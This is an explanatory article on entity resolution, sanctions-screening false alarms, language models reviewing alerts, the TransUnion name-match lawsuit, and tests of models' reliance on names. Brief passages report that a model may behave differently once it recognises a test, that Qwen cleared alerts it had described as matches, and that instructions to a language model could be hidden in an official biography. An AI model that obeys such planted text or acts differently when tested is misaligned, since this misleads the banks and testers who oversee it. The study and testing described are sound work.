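Pavani and colleagues illustrate the danger with three restaurant records. One is for Sakura Sushi in Portland, with its phone number and address, another is for Sakura Sushi in Seattle, and the third contains only the name. The third record matches Portland with a score of 0.91 and Seattle with 0.88, because it has no other details that could conflict with theirs. The program then merges the Portland and Seattle restaurants, although it never compared their records with each other.

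Such errors multiply in large databases. If one in a billion pairs of different people produces a false link, a database of 100,000 people would contain about 5 false links and one of 10 million would contain about 50,000, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population.

Following every link cut F1 on two large collections, from 54.0 to 0.0 on one of music records and from 66.7 to 0.2 on one of five million records. On a smaller set of scientific references, it raised F1 from 32.1 to 88.5 by joining records that belonged together. Pavani and colleagues suggest that following links is safe if more than 90% of the declared matches are right beforehand, but in their own data, F1 fell from 88.9 to 77.1 on a set of place records where 99.4% of the matches were right.

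They compare up to three typical records from each group before merging two groups, and stop if any comparison fails. This raised F1 on the place records to 97.2 and prevented the collapse on the five million records, but F1 reached only 27.7 on the music records, where too many of the original links were wrong.

Another approach uses the pattern of links between records. Two tight groups of records joined by a single link are probably two people. Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, tested 11 clustering methods on three artificial datasets and on 6.9 million records from South Africa's HIV laboratory tests, most of which lack a unique patient number. The best methods cut linkage errors by up to 66% compared with treating all linked records as one person. They can still merge different people if many weak links, such as those between people called John,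 together look like strong evidence. Lauren and colleagues therefore removed the weakest links before clustering.

### Records that someone has altered on purpose

All these methods treat differences between records as accidents, but someone evading sanctions may change a name or date of birth because a program will compare it. The 5.6-point deduction for a conflicting date depends on honest errors being rare, but among people who lie about their age, honest errors are not the main cause of conflicts. A language model told to answer "different" whenever it finds a conflict would be even easier to mislead, since one false date could be enough.

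Smith and colleagues left deliberate evasion out of their benchmark, so its scores don't measure how well any method resists it. Adding text to the records helps prevent accidental confusion but gives a dishonest person more to manipulate. OpenSanctions notes that public relations firms have edited the Wikipedia pages of politicians and billionaires, and expects someone to eventually hide instructions to a language model in an official biography. OpenSanctions relies mainly on parliamentary and government sources and keeps a link to the source of each claim, so a person can check where the evidence for a match came from.

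## False alarms in sanctions screening

Governments publish sanctions lists of people, companies and ships that banks and other businesses may not deal with. Banks search these lists for the names of their customers and of anyone their customers pay. The task is entity resolution with a very low base rate of true matches, because hardly anyone who opens a bank account is on a sanctions list. Even a very close match between two names is therefore weak evidence that they belong to the same person.

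### From a customer's name to an alert

When someone opens an account, the bank records their name and usually their date of birth, address and nationality. A program uses fuzzy matching to compare the name with every name and alias on the sanctions lists, and raises an alert when the similarity score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen. An employee called a level-1 analyst then compares the customer's details with the list entry, following a written policy. The analyst either clears the alert or escalates it to a level-2 investigator for a more thorough review. Banks repeat the search when the lists change, and they also screen payments, often while the customer is waiting.

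A bank that clears a listed person breaks the law and may have to pay a large fine. If it stops an innocent customer, the bank loses only some staff time, and the customer bears much of the remaining burden. Banks therefore tend to set low match thresholds and leave analysts to sort out the alerts.

### Why almost every alert is false

Suppose a bank has one million customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. Its program detects 95% of listed customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

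true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Although the program classifies 99% of customers correctly, only about one alert in 1,050 concerns a listed person. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes more than 800 hours. An analyst who cleared every alert without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so the bank can learn almost nothing from an analyst's accuracy about whether that analyst would catch a listed person.

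Better detection hardly changes this. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% adds half a true alert on average, while halving the false alarm rate removes 5,000 false alerts. But a program that compares only names can't remove false alerts about customers who have exactly the same name as a listed person.

A date of birth can rule out most false alerts. If the bank keeps only the alerts where the dates agree, the agreement rates in Splink's guide imply that about 9.3 true alerts and one false one will remain. This assumes a complete and correct date on both sides, but some list entries give only a year. If customers' birth years were spread evenly over 60 years, matching on the year alone would still leave about 170 false alerts. If an entry has no date, the analyst has only the name and whatever else the list contains.

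### Testing language models on similar names

A language model might be better than fuzzy matching at telling a variant of a name from a different name that looks like it. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, tested this at the US Federal Reserve Board. They took 260 names of organizations and 429 street addresses from the lists of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. They compared each with an identical string, an unrelated one, a variant that should match and a similar one that should not, which gave 2,756 pairs. GPT-4o helped to write the difficult ones, such as these:

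| On the list | Should match | Should not match |
|---|---|---|
| Havin Bank Limited | Havin Bank Ltd | Haven Banking Co. |
| Mellat Insurance Company | Mellat Ins. Co. | Mellot Insurance Corp. |
| 345 E. Railway Avenue | 345 East Railway Ave. | 345 W. Railway Street |

The researchers tested eight language models, a larger and a smaller one from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the models with several fuzzy matching methods. The best of these methods standardized the text, for example by replacing "ltd" with "limited", then chose a formula based on the lengths of the strings. Averaged over thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models raised 92% fewer false alarms than this method and detected 11% more true matches. The smaller models raised 80% fewer false alarms than this method and detected about as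 many true matches as the larger ones.

Much of the language models' advantage in detecting matches came from abbreviations. They detected 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method did with the original text, but only about 17% more than it did with text the researchers had standardized. The reduction in false alarms hardly depended on whether the text was standardized. Fuzzy matching gave similar scores to difficult pairs that were true matches and difficult pairs that weren't, so a higher threshold removed both. The language models mostly gave scores near 0 or near 100, and the exact threshold made little difference.

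However, the prompt asked only whether two strings represented the same name, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish entities that share a name. Every identical pair counted as a true match. A model that answered this prompt perfectly would give a score of 100 to every bank customer with exactly the same name as a listed person, although nearly all alerts for such customers are false.

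Allen and Hatfield also left out the names of individuals, because the lists contain many phonetic spellings of them. They used only countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, but the most common original languages on the OFAC lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Some of the pairs that should not match are debatable. For example, a clerk could easily misspell "Mellat" as "Mellot", and a bank would probably want an analyst to look at that alert.

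Half of the test pairs were true matches, but in the example above only one customer in 100,000 is listed. Even if that bank achieved the full 92% reduction, it would still have about 800 false alerts and at most ten true ones.

### The cost in speed

The larger language models took an average of 180 seconds to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy methods took about seven milliseconds. Comparing one million customers with 10,000 listed names, one pair at a time, would take about two days with fuzzy matching and more than 140 years with a language model. But a language model could check 10,000 alerts in about 75 minutes, so it makes sense to use one only after a faster program has ruled out most pairs.

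Allen and Hatfield propose such a staged system. It accepts identical strings as a match immediately. It gives other pairs a fuzzy score, rejects those below 45 and accepts those above 98. Only pairs in between go to a language model. This cut the average time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using the fastest of the larger models halved the remaining time. The saving should be much greater in a real bank, where nearly all pairs are unrelated, than in the test, where half of the pairs were either identical or unrelated by design.

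The researchers chose the cut-offs of 45 and 98 from results on the same data, so accuracy may be slightly lower on new names. The first step also never passes the language model a customer whose name is identical to a listed one, so a bank would need another stage, with other evidence, to clear those alerts.

### Language models as first reviewers

Huyut tested models on that later stage in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026). Huyut works for a Turkish bank and chose open models because a bank can run them in Turkey, where rules restrict sending customer data abroad. Huyut registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

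The study used 12,200 synthetic customers and 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of the customers, 1,200 represented listed people. Some of these had the listed person's exact name or an alias, and others had the name with a Turkish spelling, a different word order or a typing error. Half had a date of birth that matched the list, and the other half had a small discrepancy that the bank's policy tolerated, such as a swapped day and month.

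The other 11,000 customers were innocent. They included namesakes whose dates of birth were at least five years from any listed date, and people who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different but similar-looking family name. The rest had common Turkish names or names made by recombining parts of listed names.

Fuzzy matching raised 5,823 alerts. For each one, a model received the customer's record, the full list entry and the policy. The policy allowed it to clear an alert only if the dates of birth clearly conflicted or the names were really different, and a different nationality was not enough. Huyut compared three models with fixed rules, including one that cleared an alert only when the dates conflicted:

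| Method | Listed people missed | Missed after a correction, out of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate every alert | 0% | 0 | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 21 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 24 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 17 | 0.6 |

These figures cover only listed people for whom the search had raised an alert. A stricter rule that escalated only exact date matches missed 49.1% of them, because it treated every small discrepancy as a conflict.

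All three models sent fewer innocent customers to level 2 than the date rule did. They saved the most work on customers who shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different family name. The date rule had to escalate these customers because it could not distinguish a different name from a different spelling of the same name. Gemma escalated 7 innocent customers, and the date rule escalated 298.

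### An error that reversed the safety result

Huyut had decided in advance to consider a model safe enough if the test showed that its miss rate was less than 2 percentage points above the date rule's. At first, all three models passed. Huyut then investigated why the rule had missed anyone, since none of the listed customers was supposed to have a conflicting date.

The program that generated the customers had a bug. It created some discrepancies by changing one digit of the day of birth, but when this gave an impossible day or one after the 28th, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 30th could therefore become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict. This affected 21 customers. When they were excluded, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the safety test.

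The models had passed because they escalated nearly all of the 21 faulty cases, even though the policy allowed them to clear these. Huyut removed the customers after seeing the results and didn't rerun the experiment with corrected data, so the second analysis is less rigorous than a registered one. It is still more believable than the first, which compared the models with a rule that the faulty data had made look worse.

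The rule's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on real customers, however. Apart from the 21 mistakes, no listed customer in this test could have a conflicting date of birth, so a rule that cleared only customers with conflicting dates could not miss anyone. At a real bank, a listed person may give a false date of birth, or the list may contain a wrong one. The date rule would then clear that person every time.

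The models made different mistakes. DeepSeek mostly treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy told it not to. Language models also did this on OpenSanctions Pairs. Gemma more often treated names as different because of a typing error or a different word order. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen described the name and date as compatible but still cleared the alert. A simple program could catch this by comparing the model's decision with its stated assessments.

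If these rates applied to the bank with 10,000 false alerts, Gemma would send about 40 innocent customers to level 2, compared with about 1,800 under the date rule. It would also have about a 14% chance of clearing at least one of the nine or ten listed customers who had set off an alert. These estimates are rough, because Huyut chose the mix of customers and a real bank's alerts would be different.

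Huyut suggests having a program compare the dates and using the model only to judge the names. Nobody has tested this combination yet, but it fits the results, because the models were less accurate than simple date arithmetic, even though they assessed the date correctly in more than 98% of alerts. Larger models, or ones that reason before answering, might also do better, since Huyut tested medium-sized models with reasoning turned off.

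Banks may want to give models more information than names and dates. OpenSanctions reports that some of its customers already use language models to assess alerts, and it warns about giving those models banks' private notes. In 2023, leaked documents from the British bank Coutts described the politician Nigel Farage as a "disingenuous grifter" alongside facts about his finances. Such opinions don't help a model decide whether a customer is a person on a sanctions list, and they could bias it.

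### Listed people whom the search never finds

The first search, which used fuzzy matching, missed more listed people than the models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed customers, so neither a model nor an analyst would have seen them. It found every customer whose name exactly matched a listed name or alias and 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of names originally written in Cyrillic, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman.

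Huyut also tried adding a search that compared names as lists of numbers, as Walmart's system does with records. This raised the share of Turkish spellings found to 74% and of Cyrillic names to 96%, but it also raised the number of innocent customers flagged from 135.5 to 176.6 per 1,000. For a bank with many Turkish customers, a table of common spelling variants may reduce the risk more than a better reviewer would.

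Listed companies and ships can also avoid detection by changing their names. The new name may have nothing in common with the one on the list, and a model that compares names more accurately would be more likely to treat the two as different. Permanent identifiers are better evidence. A company usually keeps its registration number when it changes its name, and a ship keeps its seven-digit IMO number when it changes its name, owner or flag. The owners can still move the business to a new company with a new number, so a bank also needs to know who owns the new company. US sanctions extend to companies in which sanctioned parties together own at least 50%, even if the companies aren't on a list, so a name search can't find them.

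### A name match at a car dealership

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife to buy a car. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, and it came with an alert that his name matched one on the OFAC list. A salesman refused to sell him the car, saying he was on a "terrorist list", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). His wife bought the car in her own name, and Ramirez later canceled a trip to Mexico.

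The same report contained evidence that Ramirez was neither of the two listed men it named. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeals ruling in the case, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), these were Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Ramirez was born in 1976 and had the middle initial L. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, though for other information, such as bankruptcies, the company also required at least one other detail to match, such as an address or date of birth.

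TransUnion told clients in its contract that a match might not apply to the customer and that they should investigate before acting on it, according to the Northern District of California's *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC*. But the client's salesman refused to check further and treated the alert as if someone had already verified it.

Ramirez also had trouble finding out what his file contained. When he called TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him that his report had no alert. The company then sent him a copy of the report without the alert, followed by a separate letter that called his name a "potential match". The letter didn't explain how to dispute the match. TransUnion removed the alert after he consulted a lawyer and wrote to the company.

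TransUnion already knew about the problem. It had flagged Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, as a match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. Cortez sued in 2005 and won. In 2010 an appeals court upheld the verdict and criticized the company for not comparing dates of birth. TransUnion responded by requiring names to match exactly, which lowered its false alarm rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, but it still didn't compare dates of birth.

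A false-alarm rate of 0.5% still means 5,000 false alerts per million people screened. If ten in a million are on the list, at most 0.2% of alerts are correct. The phrase "potential match" was therefore true but gave readers no idea how unlikely the match was. The Ninth Circuit noted that TransUnion had no data showing that even one of its alerts was accurate.

False matches may also be more common in some communities than in others. In Yancey's census data, they were more common among mostly Hispanic surnames.

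Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The group included only people who had requested their own credit reports during about seven months of 2011, so TransUnion had probably flagged many more. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In June 2021, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages for the inaccurate alerts. The majority compared the alerts on the other 6,332 people to a defamatory letter left unsent in its writer's desk drawer.

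The ruling was about who can sue in federal court. It did not approve matching by name alone, and the majority was not surprised that the product had raised many false alarms. But the ruling gives companies less reason to correct wrong labels that no outsider has seen yet. A wrong label can stay in a file for years before someone acts on it, as the database entry for the school in Minab did.

### The rules on matching by name

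The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires US credit reporting agencies to use reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. In November 2021, the CFPB's *Advisory Opinion on Name-Only Matching* concluded that matching information to people by first and last name alone does not meet this requirement.

The CFPB withdrew the opinion on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. It argued that guidance should reduce the burden on companies, and that many of its documents contained interpretations that conflicted with the wording of the laws. It raised no specific objection to the opinion on name-only matching.

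The law has not changed, and the appeals court's decision in the Cortez case doesn't depend on the opinion. An agency that matches by name alone can therefore still lose in court, but it has less reason to fear action by the CFPB. The opinion applied only to companies that prepare reports about consumers, so it never covered a bank that screens its own customers.

The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation limits how banks can use automated decisions. It will apply from July 10, 2027, with some exceptions, according to eucrim's *The EU’s New AML Single Rulebook Regulation*. Under *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), banks may use AI to make decisions about customers. But they need "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to change how thoroughly they check someone. Customers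 can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless it concerns a report of suspicious activity to the authorities.

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) also sets conditions for banks that share information about risky customers. A bank must assess information from others before using it in a decision about a customer, and may share AI-generated information only if people have adequately supervised the process. These conditions should make it harder for one bank's false match to spread to others.

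It isn't clear whether clearing an alert counts as a decision that needs human intervention. If it does, a bank could not let a model clear nearly all alerts without involving people. Huyut recommends that people review a sample of the cleared alerts in case the model let a listed person through. But in the example bank, a random sample of 500 cleared alerts would have less than a 1% chance of including such a mistake. The bank would learn more by adding invented customers based on real list entries and counting how many the model clears.

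## Testing whether a model relies too much on a name

To find out whether names cause a model's mistakes, testers make several versions of the same case, change only the name or only the evidence, and compare the model's answers. A bank can also add invented customers to its alerts. Because it knows the right answer for each one, it can count how many listed people the model wrongly clears, but that count doesn't show whether names caused the mistakes.

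### One building record in seven versions

Suppose a city wants a model to work out what each building in its property register is for today. The model can answer fire station, restaurant, library or "cannot tell", and it also states its confidence. One invented record is enough for six tests:

| Version | Name | Evidence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hill Street Fire Station | Three fire engines in the garage, crews on duty day and night | Fire station |
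| Swapped name | Hill Street Library | Same as original | Fire station |
| Hidden name | Building A | Same as original | Fire station |
| Contradicting evidence | Hill Street Fire Station | Dining room with 60 seats, food license renewed this year | Restaurant |
| Two namesakes | Hill Street Fire Station, in both Ashby and Milton | Fire engines in Ashby, dining room in Milton | Fire station in Ashby, restaurant in Milton |
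| Invented name | Velthorpe Street Fire Station | Same as original | Fire station |
| No evidence | Hill Street Fire Station | None | Fire station, with less confidence |

A model that always answered "fire station" would get most of the table right and would be wrong only on the two versions with a dining room.

### Swapping the name

If a model answers consistently when nothing changes, but its answer changes from "fire station" to "library" when only the name changes, the name caused the change. This test doesn't show why the name mattered, and an answer that stays the same may be wrong both times.

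In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) tested how swapping names affects models' answers to reading questions. They filled 26 question templates with pairs of names of the same gender, then exchanged the names. If the first person in a story lends the second a book, for example, the borrower should be the second person whether that is Hillary or Emily. Models trained on SQuAD, a popular set of reading questions, switched between the first and second person in 7% to 16% of the swaps. Names from the news were among the most disruptive. One model, RoBERTa-large, switched in 34.6% of the swaps involving "Hillary".

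A model could be consistent without being accurate. The smaller of two XLNet models changed its choice in only 7.3% of the swaps but scored 54.5 out of 100 on the questions, so it often gave the same wrong answer before and after a swap. The larger one changed its choice twice as often but scored 82.9. The names were mostly common American ones, so the results may not hold for rare names or other languages.

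Some current models are still sensitive to names. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, asked 508 multiple-choice questions about scenes from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama whose characters insult each other politely. They then replaced the characters' names with two different sets of pseudonyms and left the dialogue, ranks and relationships unchanged. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the models' reasoning turned off:

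| Model | Original names | First pseudonyms | Second pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8 | 56.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on expert readings of the drama | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.0 |

Qwen3.8-Max led DeepSeek by six points with the original names but had no lead with the pseudonyms. Qwen may have memorized the plot, or what viewers had written about the characters. DeepSeek's two scores with pseudonyms differ by three points, almost as much as its score dropped on average when the names were replaced, so testers should try more than one replacement name.

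### Hiding the name and contradicting it

Hiding the name shows whether a model can answer from the evidence alone. If it correctly identifies a building labeled "Building A" but mistakenly calls the same building a library when its name includes "Library", it could interpret the evidence but gave the name more weight. But a correct answer without the name doesn't show that the model uses the evidence when it also has the name.

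*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) tested Laya, a small model that sorts texts into categories. Each category has a name, such as "billing", and a sentence describing what belongs in it. On 951 synthetic questions, a version of Laya that the researchers had trained further was right 86.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 85.3% when letters replaced the names and 83.8% when the descriptions were missing. Either clue was almost enough by itself, so hiding one couldn't show which the model would follow if they conflicted.

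The researchers then paired each category's name with another category's description. The model chose the category with the right name 58.8% of the time and the one with the right description 33.1% of the time. The share of choices that matched the name ranged from 41.9% for company departments to 93.7% for "positive", "negative" and "neutral".

It is debatable whether a model should always follow the description over the name in such a test. Someone who sees a category called "positive" described as containing negative reviews could reasonably suspect a typing error. The building record avoids this problem because the question is about the building's present use, and a working dining room is better evidence of that than a name.

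Natural contradictions, like the Wikipedia sentences in which "Bromwich" is a rugby player, are more realistic but harder to collect. A model that passes this test can still rely too much on names when the evidence is weak or missing, as some did in Wang and Song's celebrity test.

### Namesakes and invented names

If two buildings share a name, a model that reliably gets both right must be using something other than the name. A test that asks whether two records describe the same building also needs some pairs that match. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by always answering "different".

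The evidence in a test can also give away the answer. In their benchmark of medieval names, Chen and Zhang required the two descriptions of one person to come from independent sources, because a model could match two copies of the same text without understanding either. When they gave models descriptions of other people instead, accuracy was much lower. This suggests that the models had benefited from the right evidence and not just from more text, although the researchers told the models about the mismatch, which probably made them more cautious.

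An invented name tests whether the model is using memorized information about the particular entity. "Velthorpe Street Fire Station" keeps the words "Fire Station" but removes the name that the model could link to information about the Hill Street building. If the model does equally well with the real and invented names but worse with "Building A", it was relying on the meaning of "Fire Station".

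In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) made two versions of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. They then asked models 1,200 questions that required combining several facts. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and almost zero with invented ones. When given all the relevant documents, models did as well or better with invented names, perhaps because remembered facts no longer distracted them.

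Real names gave an advantage when a program had to find the documents first, largely because it found fewer of the right ones for invented names. So if a model does worse with an invented name, testers should check that it received the same evidence as it did for the real name.

### Removing the evidence

Without the fire engines, "fire station" is still the best answer, but the model should be less confident. The right confidence level depends on the base rate. If 90% of the city's buildings with "Fire Station" in their names still house a fire crew, confidence should fall to about 90%. A model that stays at 99% gives the name too much weight, and one that drops to 50% gives it too little.

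*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a model's confidence changed by less than 6% when it received 6 frames of a video instead of 18. The paper describes this as a failure because the model had 67% less evidence. But six frames may still show the answer, in which case confidence shouldn't fall much. A better test removes the evidence needed to answer the question.

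Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, do this with models that check claims against a text. The model gives a verdict and cites the sentences that support it. The researchers delete those sentences, ask again, and repeat the process several times. They calculate

immediate sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first deletion ÷ accuracy before it)

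Accuracy here is the share of answers matching the verdict that was correct for the full text. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the sensitivity is 0.25. A model that always switched to "not enough information" would have a sensitivity of 1.

The models often kept their verdicts after the supporting sentence was removed. Llama 3 8B, for example, can then cite a different, irrelevant sentence as support for a claim about the band Queen. Some of these verdicts may be justified, because other sentences in a text can support the same claim.

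A model's stated confidence can still be useful. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence was lower when it answered medical questions wrongly or with "unknown" than when it answered correctly, although its confidence didn't always match its accuracy.

### Counting changed answers and followed names

Two simple measures summarize the results of swaps and contradictions:

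flip rate = swaps that change the answer ÷ all swaps

name-following rate = conflicts where the model gives the answer the name suggests ÷ all conflicts

Suppose a tester gives 200 buildings misleading names but keeps the evidence that shows what each building is used for. The model changes 40 answers, 24 of them to the use the new name suggests and 16 to "cannot tell". Its flip rate, the share of answers that changed, is 20%, but its name-following rate, the share that changed to match the new name, is 12%. In the other 16 cases, the model may have detected the conflict between name and evidence and responded too cautiously, which would call for a different remedy than relying too much on the name.

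The tester should also ask about each unchanged record twice. If the two answers differ for 5% of the records, the name isn't responsible for the full 20%.

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when changing a name changes its answers, because some answers may go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. The trained model in the study by Kang and colleagues kept its average score when the characters' names changed, but some of its individual answers may still have changed.

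### When 95% confidence is badly wrong

Calibration needs a separate check for typical names, which fit their entities, and misleading ones, which don't. For each group, testers can calculate

calibration gap = average stated confidence − accuracy

Suppose a model always states 95% confidence. It is right about 99% of 950 buildings with typical names and 20% of 50 buildings with misleading ones:

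| Names | Buildings | Expected correct | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 950 | 940.5 | 99% | 95% | −4 |
| Misleading | 50 | 10 | 20% | 95% | +75 |
| All | 1,000 | 950.5 | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The model looks perfectly calibrated overall because two errors cancel out. It is slightly underconfident about buildings with typical names and extremely overconfident about those with misleading names, but typical names are much more common. Buildings with misleading names make up 5% of the total but account for about 80% of the mistakes. If the city accepts every answer with at least 90% confidence, it will accept all 40 wrong answers about buildings with misleading names.

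The Brier score for the misleading names is 0.72, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence. The problem is also hard to see in the overall score, which looks excellent at 0.05.

A random sample of 100 buildings would contain only about five misleading names, so testers have to look for more or create them. They can show only the names to people, or to a different model, and count a name as misleading if it leads to a wrong guess. Selecting cases that the tested model itself gets wrong would make it look worse than it is.

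Even a test with 50 misleading names gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy on such names. If the model gets 10 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. A test of this size is enough to detect a serious problem but not to compare two similar models.

Adding misleading names also changes the overall score. The same model would get 59.5% right on a test with equal numbers of typical and misleading names. Testers should report a separate score for each group, then weight the scores by how common each group is where the model will be used.

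### Getting every version right

A model's average score across versions may not show how often it gets every version of a record right. A model that fails one of the six versions of each building's record averages 83% but gets no building entirely right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability in 18 models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark isn't about names. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the questions come in groups of four, with differences in wording, objects or layout within each group.

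The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a group, they averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. These scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong.

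Some of the gap between a model's score on single questions and its score on whole groups is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and requiring it to be right on repeated tries lowers the figure further. A low score for whole groups therefore doesn't prove that the changes confused the model.

Testers can separate the effect of changing a building record from random variation by asking about the original as many times as they ask about the altered versions. Suppose a model answers correctly all six times for 95% of buildings when it sees the original each time, but for only 70% when it sees six different versions. Random variation can't explain most of that difference, so the changes to the name or evidence must affect the model's answers.

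### Problems with the tests

Changing a name can change the correct answer. If the only other evidence were "a brick building with wide doors", the model should give the name some weight, and it might be right to switch from "fire station" to "library". The ideal flip rate is zero only if the other evidence settles the answer. Kang and colleagues had two models check that their questions still made sense after the renaming, and removed 17 of 525 because the answer depended on a name or a problem remained. Mistakes in the test data can matter just as much. A bug in Huyut's invented birth dates made three models seem safe.

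If a model has learned about a particular building, hiding the building's name removes useful information, so a lower score isn't necessarily a sign of a shortcut. A lower score also doesn't prove that the model was relying on memory. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models on writing formal descriptions of software and found that renaming lowered a Qwen model's score by 4.9 points even on tasks it had never seen. Renaming also cut Claude Opus 4.8's score by about a third, but most of the loss came from tasks where the grader required random names that no model could have known.

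Invented names may look artificial. Models can recognize a test, as they did with Vohra and Ravikiran's identical applications, and may then behave differently. Testers can reduce this risk by putting each version in a separate conversation and using obscure real names as well as invented ones.

Asking the model to explain its answer can't replace these tests, because the model may mention the fire engines even if the name decided the answer. Deleting the fire engines from the record is a more direct way to find out whether they mattered. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examined a model that forecasts events from news articles and explains its reasoning. The researchers removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all, and compared the change in the forecast with the change in the explanation. The correlation was only 0.215, where 1 would mean that larger changes in the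 forecast always came with larger changes in the explanation. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers measured changes in the explanation by comparing its words and characters, and a model can reword an explanation without changing its meaning.

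## Training models to give names the right weight

If tests show that a model mistakes restaurants for fire stations because of their names, its developers can change the training examples, the way the model learns from them, or the answers they reward. They can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its inputs and how people use its answers.

### Changing the names in the examples

If "Madrid" is labeled as a place in 98% of a recognizer's training examples, the recognizer soon learns almost nothing more from the words around it. Developers can replace each name with another of the same type, or mask it with a placeholder such as "person". This weakens the link between the name and its label, so the context becomes the more reliable clue.

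Researchers have tried both on relation extraction, the task of working out from a sentence how two named things are connected, such as one company investing in another. *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023) showed that a model could often take a shortcut on the task's standard benchmark, picking the right relation from the two names even when the rest of the sentence was deleted.

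Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, compared several remedies on general, financial and biomedical text. They tested each model on the original sentences and on copies with names that the model had not seen in training. These are the F1 scores for one of their two models:

| Method | General, original | General, new names | Financial, original | Financial, new names | Biomedical, original | Biomedical, new names |
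|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.1 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
| Masking | 63.6 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Replacement | 66.6 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 56.2 | 46.7 |
| Learned noise | 70.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

Masking and replacement lowered every score, even on the sentences with new names, where they should have helped most. This may be partly because careless replacement produces nonsense. *Entity-to-Text based Data Augmentation for various Named Entity Recognition Tasks* (2022) gives the example of "EU's German wing", which can become "EU's World War Two wing" because the benchmark labels both names "miscellaneous".

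Developers can also add training examples in which the name or the model's memory contradicts the evidence. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, made 99,094 of these by changing the answers in existing reading passages. In one, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Bernadette Soubirous, and "Kiyomori" becomes the right answer. A model can answer such questions correctly only by following the text. Some of the changes are implausible, such as a man born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the quality check covered only the structure of 200 examples. The paper provides data rather than a trained model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

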